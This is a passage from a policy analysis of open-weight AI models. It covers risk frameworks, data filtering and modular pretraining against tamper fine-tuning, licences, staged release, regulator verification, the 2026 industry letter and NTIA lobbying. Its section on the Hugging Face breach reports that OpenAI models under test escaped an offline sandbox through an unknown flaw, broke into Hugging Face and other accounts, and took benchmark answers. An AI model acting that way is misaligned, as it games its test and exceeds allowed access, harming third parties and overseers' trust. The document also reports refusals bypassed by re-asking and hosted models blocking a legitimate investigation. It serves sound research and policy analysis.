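A test is more useful if the developer decides in advance which result would stop the release. Many companies now write such decisions into a risk framework, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. For an open-weight developer, it matters most whether the framework names a capability level at which the weights would stay private.

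OpenAI's High level comes close to this. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT Agent, which it hosts itself, as High in biology and chemistry. It could apply filters and monitor accounts for that product, but could not have done so for downloaded copies of gpt-oss.

Meta published the current version of its framework in April 2026, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta rates a model's risk as critical, high, or moderate and lower, based on how much the model would contribute to particular catastrophic scenarios. If the contribution would be substantial, Meta promises to deploy the model only after putting safeguards in place and validating them. An earlier version went further and said Meta would stop developing a model if it could not mitigate a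 critical risk. Under the current version, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a release, and open and closed releases go through the same process.

This leaves a great deal to Meta's judgement of its safeguards. For example, in the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta rated its Muse Spark model as probably high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, but found the remaining risk acceptable for use within its Meta AI service. In the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, it similarly rated a variant's remaining risk as "moderate or lower" for a chat interface. Neither rating would apply to published weights, because users could remove at least some of the safeguards that lowered the risk.

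In August 2026 Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that when Meta later released version 1.3, it still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3. Meta has committed to updating a model's risk report promptly when the model moves from closed to open release. Outsiders can check that update for evidence that Meta has considered what the model can do once its safeguards are gone.

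Other American and European developers have promised less. Nvidia's 2025 framework scores a model's risk from 1 to 5, and the score determines who has to approve it. As of July 2025, Mistral had published only a framework for screening what users type, with no tests of dangerous capabilities, according to Özcan and colleagues. The company had reportedly agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a fuller framework for models with systemic risk.

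In a framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green model with open weights and ordinary documentation. A yellow model needs restrictions, such as access only for approved researchers, while the developer considers a wider release. If a model crosses a red line in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, the developer should suspend the release and reassess it. The red lines come from a general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

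Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model should reach a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them all. They would set the threshold using four factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. The threshold is therefore not fixed, and the same model could be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable in two years if hospitals, software companies and laboratories had improved their defences. This is reasonable risk analysis, but a developer that wants to publish can always argue that society is resilient enough.

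The framework is also a set of recommendations for developers in general. Z.ai helped write it, but that is a weaker commitment than promising to withhold its own weights.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer that wants its model to pass a worst-case test has to start early, because knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model. The most promising method so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data without documents about dual-use biology, which has both medical and military applications.

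A list of key terms flagged suspicious documents with little computation. In one version, a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model, and the filtered models did no worse on general tests.

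The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models still did poorly on questions about the removed subjects. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, so an honest company adapting a filtered model would be unlikely to restore it by accident.

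Ten thousand steps is a much better result than a few hundred, but it is not a large obstacle in itself, since the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. O'Brien and colleagues think a real attacker would have more trouble finding good training material than paying for the computation. The public dataset they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and contains only relatively harmless stand-ins for the most dangerous information.

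Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied to them. When given a scientific abstract that contained the answer, filtered models could use it about as readily as other models could. Someone could therefore connect a filtered model to a search tool to look up what it had not learned. The researchers note that a person who can find the text could often read it without the model's help. They also added circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics. This stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

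It is unclear how well these results would hold for a leading model. The test models were trained on 550 billion tokens and DeepSeek-V3 on about 27 times as many, and a larger model might work out some of the filtered facts from the science left in its training data. The tests also covered only one subject, using multiple-choice and similar questions. Filtering seems to work less well against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which do not depend on a few specialised documents.

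OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. It filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The remaining half may have been enough for the model to learn from. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developer also explains what it removed and tests the result.

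Researchers have tried for years to make finished models resist tampering, mainly by training them against simulated attacks or by scrambling what they know about a topic. Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of these defences often say they withstand thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but other teams usually break them within several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

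The results conflict partly because each team chooses its own attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) proposes a common set of tests and applies it to 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of attack. A shared benchmark would let a regulator compare two developers' claims. But a developer could train its model specifically against the known attacks, so a regulator would want to add some that the developer had not seen.

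Filtering has a commercial drawback, because a model that knows no virology is of little use to a vaccine company. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way around this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, a technology company, and two at Anthropic. They add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time. Specialist knowledge therefore collects mainly in the module, so deleting the module removes much of it.

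A developer could keep the whole model on its own servers for approved customers and publish the weights without the sensitive modules. It could get the same result by training separate models on differently filtered data, but this would cost far more, since one training run replaced five in the main experiment.

Roland and colleagues tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the training data, and better when half of the data had no subject labels. On the deleted subjects, the modular model performed like a normal model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model performed like one 85% of the way through. Neither figure could fall to zero, because general ability in English helps a model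 predict the text of a virology paper.

The modular models also resisted attempts to retrain them, but these attempts used only about half a million tokens per subject, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, so how well the method would resist a serious attacker is still largely unknown. Roland and colleagues have not tried it on a leading model, and they do not know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would make the modules less separate. Some skills may be impossible to separate. For example, finding a software flaw takes much the same ability whether the aim is to repair or exploit it, so removing that ability would also make the model less useful to defenders.

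### Documents and licences

Developers usually publish a model card, which describes a model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. They often add a longer technical report. Practice has varied even among large companies. Özcan and colleagues complained in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment against its own framework, which at the time did not require one.

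Meta has since promised a report for every frontier release, open or closed, covering the risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for releasing the model. Meta can redact trade secrets but says it will explain its redactions where it safely can. Tse and colleagues also propose that developers disclose whether a model reasons at length before it answers, and whether their safety monitoring covers all of that reasoning or only the final answer.

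Good documentation especially helps honest users. A hospital, for example, needs to know that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have also published separate filter models that a business can run alongside the main one, but someone with bad intentions will leave the filter out. DeepSeek has been open about this kind of limit. Tse and colleagues cite its peer-reviewed paper on R1 on the risk that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if someone bypasses a model's safeguards.

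A developer can use the licence to forbid certain uses, such as making weapons, and some licences exclude whole regions. A licence mainly influences people who have something to lose from breaking it, such as a bank, whose lawyers will read the terms. A developer can also cite a violation when asking a host to remove a model. But Tse and colleagues note that restrictions often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads it again. The next user may then not know that the original developer prohibited anything.

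Licence terms can also hinder scrutiny. Casper and colleagues found that some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some use legal language or technical obstacles to discourage tests of their safeguards. University researchers probably can't ignore such terms the way a misuser can. A developer could avoid this problem by explicitly permitting safety testing in its licence.

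### Releasing in stages and watching the hosts

In a staged release, developers give a model to a small group first and widen access as they learn more. This gives them time to change the model, add safeguards or cancel the release. OpenAI used a version of this approach for GPT-2.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the lab cited the model's potential for both good and harmful uses and first let approved security partners examine it in a controlled setting. It then widened hosted access and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Z.ai's own statement in a framework the lab co-wrote, so it is better evidence of what the lab intended than of how thorough the checks were.

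Even a serious trial period may show the developer many ordinary mistakes but few determined attacks. People who plan to misuse a model have good reason to wait for the weights, since they know the developer can monitor the hosted version. Security partners can make up for the lack of attacks if the developer lets them modify the model as well as send it requests.

Researchers have also looked for ways to let people run a model without giving them all of it. A developer could keep some layers on its own servers, tie the model to particular chips, or encrypt the weights. Casper and colleagues found serious problems with each idea. Splitting a model slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Tying a model to chips requires specialised hardware, and methods for running an encrypted model work only for models far smaller than those people use. At best, these methods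 would serve as a step before full release.

Once the weights are public, the developer can watch for dangerous derivatives on hosting sites and ask the sites to remove them. If it also runs a hosted version of the model, it can study abuse there to guess what people are doing with downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers and hosts share warnings about incidents, and that hosts do some identity checks on their users.

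The number of derivatives makes monitoring difficult. Casper and colleagues report that the larger gpt-oss model alone had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights which model a derivative came from, but tracing the relationships among all the models on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights, though ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can erase many of these marks. Monitoring is likely to find popular, honestly labeled derivatives but miss private copies altogether.

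### What a regulator could check

Once a model's weights are public, a regulator that doubts the developer's test results can download the model and run its own tests, including a worst-case fine-tuning test, without asking permission. With a closed model, it would need the developer's cooperation. But a check that might stop a release has to happen before the weights are public, so the developer of an open model has to provide access too.

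| Step | What a regulator could verify | What it would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests and worst-case fine-tuning | Its own results, if it has the weights | That the developer's team tried as hard as a real attacker would |
| Decision under a risk framework | Who approved the release, and on what evidence | That they would have refused if the evidence had been worse |
| Data filtering | What the model knows, before and after fine-tuning | What the developer removed, unless an auditor can inspect the data |
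| Documentation | Whether the developer published it, and whether its test results hold up | That it leaves out nothing important |
| Licence terms | The text, and any action against violators | That users obey |
| Staged release | The dates, and who had access | That safety was the reason for the delay |
| Monitoring of hosts | Removal requests and the hosts' records | That copies elsewhere are not causing harm |

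Published reports rarely give enough detail to repeat a test exactly. Wallace and colleagues only outlined their methods, because a full account could have helped attackers. OpenAI could show a regulator the details in confidence so that the regulator could judge whether the simulated attack was strong enough. Tse and colleagues argue that auditors of open models need full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, since attackers will have the same access after release.

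Claims about training data are the hardest to verify. A model's weights include no record of the documents it was trained on, and a model may fail a biology test because its developer filtered the data or because the model is weak. Cryptographers have designed proofs that would let a developer show that it left out certain data without revealing the rest. According to Casper and colleagues, producing such a proof for a model with billions of weights and trillions of training tokens would currently take far too much computation. Until that changes, a regulator would have to send auditors to inspect the data and the filtering records, and would need the legal power to do so before the developer releases the model.

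## What do open-weight developers argue, and do the arguments hold?

Open-weight developers argue that published weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and give customers more control. They also argue that defenders need open models to resist cyberattacks, that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect, and that restrictions would push progress abroad. The economic arguments are strong, and even Anthropic, a closed developer, accepts most of them. The security arguments are weaker. An open model clearly helped one company investigate a serious breach in July 2026, but nobody has shown that open weights help defenders more than attackers.

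All six arguments appear in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the joint letter of 24 July 2026 from Microsoft and 24 other organisations. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer can't control a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that governments should not prohibit open weights. The letter contains no figures and cites no studies, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. It mainly argues against prohibition, so even its good arguments may have little force against most of the rules in force or before Congress, which require tests, reports or approval.

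### Access, competition and customer control

The signatories write that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training their own or paying a leading lab's price for every task. They want organisations to use small, specialised models for routine work and save the most powerful ones for the hardest problems.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) collected some evidence on price when it tested models' hacking skills in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, on tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and a closed developer could in principle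 charge just as little. But when the weights are public, any host can offer the same model, so the developer can't charge much more than its rivals do. Attackers can also get these savings, since the tasks were hacking tasks.

The signatories expect open weights to create competition among model developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. Dario Amodei agreed, at least for some uses, in the reply Anthropic published a few days later. It is less certain how long this competition will last, because it depends on companies continuing to give away expensive models at a short-term loss.

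The argument about control is stronger. A customer that runs a model itself keeps its data, adapts the model as it likes and doesn't depend on one supplier. AISI considers it a real benefit that no provider can change or withdraw a model the customer is already running. By contrast, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026. A company that rents an open model from a cloud host has less control than one with its own machines, but it can move the same model to another host.

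Nearly every open model provides these benefits, including the many that are too weak to do serious harm. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Someone could therefore accept all three arguments and still want the few most capable models to pass a test before release.

### The Hugging Face breach

The signatories' first security argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with comparable capabilities to detect, simulate and respond to cyberattacks. The best evidence for this comes from a breach at Hugging Face earlier the same month.

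OpenAI had been testing several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of skill at exploiting software flaws. OpenAI (2026) said it had weakened the models' refusals and left off its usual filters to measure their full capabilities. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with code packages, used it to get online, and looked for the answers to the test. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, broke into it, and took solutions from its database.

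The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and ran potentially destructive cloud commands only in a mode that simulates the result. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the models reached was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. The models also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

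When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose model was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out on 20 July. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in OpenAI's own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the breach.

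Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, flagged an intrusion. Investigators then wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the attacker had done and which credentials it had touched. They first tried leading closed models, but the requests contained many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

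The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Because the model ran in-house, neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders.

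It is a strong case. Hugging Face has an interest in the story because it hosts open models and signed the letter, but OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already investigating with its own open models when the two companies made contact. The episode shows that a closed model's safeguards can obstruct legitimate work during an emergency, and that an open model can take over immediately.

However, GLM-5.2 was almost certainly worse at hacking than the models it was helping to investigate. Hugging Face needed a competent model that would do the work, and it managed without one of "comparable capabilities". A model that strong would be more useful for finding unknown flaws in a defender's own systems before an attacker does.

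Closed developers can also reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. But this would be little help to a small hospital that had not been approved before an attack began, and even an approved hospital would have to send its data to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a vetted model ready to run on their own machines, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

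The attacking models were closed, which supports the signatories' claim that closed models are not inherently safe. But OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt its prototype afterwards, which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Amodei accepts much of the letter but disputes this part. He thinks broad access to powerful models is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, he argues, citing Operation Warp Speed, the accelerated US programme for Covid-19 vaccines.

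The letter does not mention biology, and its reasoning about software does not easily apply to it. A software company that learns of a flaw can often send a fix to millions of machines within days. A vaccine maker has to develop a product, test it on people, manufacture it and get it to everyone who needs it. AI could speed up some of these steps, but if the rest remain slow, giving attackers and defenders the same model would favour the attackers.

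This is also a forecast. In OpenAI's 2025 worst-case test, the retrained gpt-oss did not reach the company's High risk level for biology. Later models are much stronger, and Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle the question. Testing can show whether a model would help someone make a virus, but not how quickly a country could respond to an outbreak, so regulators would still have to judge whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

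There is more evidence on cybersecurity. Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says defenders can't adopt AI as easily as attackers can, and he blames organisational politics more than technology, ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports. An automated defence might break something the business relies on, so the security team has to do a lot of work beforehand to show that it is safe, which attackers don't have to do. Chismon therefore expects AI-enabled attacks to grow, while automated defence might struggle to keep up.

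The NCSC recommends that defenders start by automating low-risk tasks, often ones where the AI advises a person instead of changing a system. Hugging Face's log analysis was a task of this kind, so its success is only weak evidence about whether AI could safely run a company's defences. Chismon was talking about AI in general, though, and attackers would keep much of this advantage even if nobody published another open model.

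### What attackers have done with open models

The clearest official evidence that attackers use open models came in November 2026, when the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks. These programs direct AI agents to probe a network and were originally intended for authorised security tests. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other companies' models.

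The frameworks are common. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running them on 8,105 host machines, though some of these presumably belong to legitimate testers. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the FBI warned on 5 December of AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure around the world that had been under way since at least October. These reports are good evidence that AI-assisted attacks are widespread, but not that open models are responsible for most of them.

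The NCSC judged that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now. The agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

An open-weight developer could fairly say that its models have not made any new kind of attack possible, but existing kinds of attack can do more damage in total if they become easy enough. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an AI agent can find in minutes. The agency does not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access to closed ones. Without open models, some attackers would probably buy more resold access, but closed developers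 can shut down the accounts they detect.

Before the autumn, most documented misuse involved closed models, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank. It cites, for example, OpenAI's disruption of a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams. This is weaker evidence that open models are safe than it looks, because nobody has records of what criminals do with models they run on their own computers.

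### Does inspection make models safer?

The signatories also argue that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety. Many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. A few closed models, by contrast, could fail in ways outsiders don't notice, and each would be a single point of failure for everyone who relied on it.

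Researchers do benefit from having the weights. AISI says that some of its safety research requires them. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 while the model was available only through a hosted service. The hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of their cyber tests. They would not have faced this limit if they had been able to run the weights on their own machines.

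Inspecting open models is less useful for fixing flaws than for finding them. Users of open-source software install fixes to protect themselves, but an attacker has no reason to replace a model that helps with attacks. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code or carry out simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers overcame the refusals by asking again a few times. Publishing these findings provides a useful warning but does not make downloaded copies safer.

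The comparison with software also fails because a programmer can understand source code by reading it, but nobody can do that with the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Most open-weight developers do not publish the training data that would help explain the weights.

The criticism of closed models is sounder. OpenAI did not realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. Outsiders can inspect a closed model only if its developer agrees. OpenAI, for example, has asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models behaved during the incident. The worry about single points of failure also applies to some extent to open models, because a flaw in a popular one can pass to thousands of models derived from it.

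### Would limits help foreign rivals?

The letter's title is about American leadership, and its signatories warn that premature restrictions would drive innovation overseas. They expect the United States to lead more through wide use of AI in factories, hospitals, farms and schools than through having the best model.

The Hugging Face breach illustrates their concern. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) noted that an American company had to rely on a Chinese model to respond to an attack by American models. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model for cyber work in June 2026, and Kimi K3, which overtook it in July, is also Chinese. An American law against publishing weights would not have removed either model.

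But Chinese developers took this lead while no federal law limited American releases, so regulation can't be the main reason for it. A more likely reason is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make more money by keeping their best models closed. New restrictions could weaken the American position, but how much depends on the restriction. A ban on publishing would end American competition in open models, while a month of testing would probably do a developer little harm.

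Amodei, by contrast, most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. That danger exists whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army. American open releases don't reduce the danger, since China's army can download them too, as it allegedly did with Llama.

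The two sides are closer on distillation. The signatories ask lawmakers not to confuse distillation as an ordinary way of improving models with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, and they want targeted legal and commercial measures against those attempts. Amodei endorses such measures, and he believes industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, though not ahead of them. If he is right, enforcement against it would leave open models further behind.

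### Marginal risk and the capability gap

The best argument for a particular release may be that its marginal risk is small, but the signatories barely use it. To judge that risk, regulators need to know how far open models trail closed ones.

AISI compared open and closed models in July 2026. It gave them 70 short hacking tasks, the easiest suited to a technically trained novice and the hardest requiring a decade of experience. It also had them attack simulated corporate networks, one of which requires 32 steps in sequence and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and compared their release dates.

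| Test | Open model | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None: it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore describes the best open model, not a typical one. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 used other organisations' data to estimate a gap of four to eight months for AI in general. AISI thinks its cyber tests slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It puts less weight on the simulated networks, which are few and have no defenders.

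A gap of a few months between the best closed models and comparable open-weight models can support either side. A developer can argue that the danger already exists, and that withholding one model would only delay attackers until somebody else, perhaps abroad, published an equivalent. AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to use those closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

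Suppose that in January a closed model becomes the first able to break into a common type of hospital computer system. Its safeguards block most attackers, and the hospitals need six months to replace the system. If open models trail by seven months, the hospitals finish in time. If they trail by four, attackers can use an unrestricted model against some hospitals for two months. In the second case, a rule that delayed the open release by two months would be valuable because it would give the hospitals time to finish, even though it could not stop the capability from spreading eventually.

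The two sides also compare open models with different baselines. AISI and CAISI switch off closed models' safeguards where they can, to measure the most a model can do. Criminals normally face those safeguards, so an open model that is four months behind on a test may still be the most useful hacking model they can get. How much it helps them depends on how easily they can trick closed models or buy resold access to them, which AISI's comparison did not measure.

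A gap in months also doesn't show how dangerous either kind of model is. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would make the same jump. Kimi K3 had not done so by July. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, it never took full control of the target, while the best closed models did on about 20. In the simulated network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

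Kimi K3 still did much better than GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI and AISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. Kimi K3 was a considerable advance over the open models people could already download, but not over closed models, four of which had completed the same attack in earlier tests.

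### Regulating uses instead of models

Another argument appears in the letter only as a request for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". The general argument is that governments should regulate what people do with AI and the systems they build with it, rather than the models themselves. The same weights can help a doctor write notes or a criminal write fraudulent emails. Their effects also depend heavily on what tools, data and permissions someone gives the model.

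The attacks the NCSC described fit this view fairly well. The attackers had added a hacking framework to a general-purpose model and aimed it at badly protected systems, and breaking into those systems was already a crime. The agency's eight-point advice is all for potential victims. It includes taking services off the public internet, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting decoys that reveal an intruder, none of which requires any change to the models.

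Rules about use work better on people and organizations the authorities can find, such as a bank that screens loan applicants with AI, than on an anonymous criminal abroad. The police can ask the developer of a closed model for account records, but the developer of an open model has none for copies that people run themselves. RUSI wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before criminal use of the models becomes routine.

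The Hugging Face breach poses a different problem, because no person decided to break in. Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped in 1988 and disrupted much of the early internet. The breach happened during an internal test, so a law that covered only finished products and their uses would not have applied.

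Waiting for demonstrated harm before regulating also works poorly for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. A regulator could sensibly rely on rules about how models are used for most open models and still require tests of the most capable ones before release.

### What is evidence and what is forecast

Evidence supports the arguments about price and customer control, as well as the narrower claim that an open model can help defenders when closed ones refuse. Outside researchers have learned things from published weights, and Chinese developers made the leading open models for cyber work in the summer of 2026. How far open models trail closed ones has also been measured, though the measurement dates from July and covers only cybersecurity.

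Three of the claims are forecasts: that defenders will gain more than attackers, that inspection will make released models safer overall, and that limits would make the United States lose its lead. Amodei's warning about biology is also a forecast. The argument from marginal risk is partly a forecast, because tests can measure what a new model adds today but not how quickly defenders will adapt to it. Better records of which models attackers use would help with the cyber dispute. In biology, nobody would want to wait for records of attacks, so regulators will have to decide using pre-release tests and estimates of how fast a country could respond.

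## What forms does engagement with policymakers take?

Open-weight developers answer public consultations, testify, brief officials, help write definitions and standards, propose voluntary rules for their industry, and spend money on lobbying and elections. A non-profit with one policy specialist can answer a consultation or join a working group, but only large companies and investors can pay for dozens of lobbyists. Written submissions to agencies usually become public, but what developers say in private meetings rarely does, so it is much easier to find out who took part in a decision than who changed it.

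### Written evidence: the 2024 consultation on open weights

In a public consultation, an agency publishes questions and anyone may answer before a deadline. President Biden ordered one on open weights in October 2023, and NTIA ran it. NTIA staff first held a listening session with non-profits, according to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024).

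NTIA gave the public 30 days to respond to *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It first asked how to define "open" and "widely available", and whether weights should count as widely available once, say, 10,000 organisations have them, or a million. It also asked how long an open model usually takes to match a closed one, and how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and other software. NTIA (2024) reported receiving more than 300 comments.

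Meta (2024) sent policymakers more than 45 pages. It asked for common standards for measuring risk in both open and closed models, and for a federal law so that companies would not face different rules in each state. It warned that if the United States restricted open models, other countries would supply them instead. It compared such restrictions to past export controls on encryption in web browsers, many of which the government later withdrew. But Meta did not promise to publish every model. It had limited access to Audiobox, an audio model, because people might use it to impersonate others' voices, and it said that publishing a model might make no business sense when training the next generation could cost over $1 billion.

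GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, argued that governments should regulate complete AI systems and their uses instead of models. Its *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI* adds that the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions on sharing models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, EleutherAI argued that people who deploy an open model could search its training data for signs that it was unsafe for their purpose, and could run it privately on medical or financial records.

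The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, argued the opposing case in its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024). It stressed that nobody can reverse the release of weights, and that developers have no reliable way to rule out unexpected capabilities, even after training. However, it accepted that the models available at the time probably did not pose catastrophic risks.

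NTIA considered restricting open weights and accepting or promoting openness, but chose to monitor open weights while preparing to act. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to collect evidence and keep the option of restricting some of them later. This advice covers only "currently available systems" (NTIA fact sheet, 2024). According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency admitted that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future models.

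In the short term, NTIA's conclusion was close to what Meta and GitHub had asked for. NTIA also judged open weights by their marginal risk, as Meta had urged. But even MIRI had not claimed that existing models were catastrophically dangerous, so NTIA could have reached the same conclusion without pressure from industry. The agency also kept the option of restricting later models, which partly met the concerns of MIRI's side. NTIA did not publish a draft before the consultation, so there is no earlier version to show what the comments changed.

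Answering a consultation requires only staff time, but a good answer takes a lot of it. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, complained that the comment period was too short. A small group can save time by signing a joint submission. Civil society organisations and academics signed a joint letter to the Commerce Secretary, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), and many also sent their own comments.

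### Testimony and private briefings

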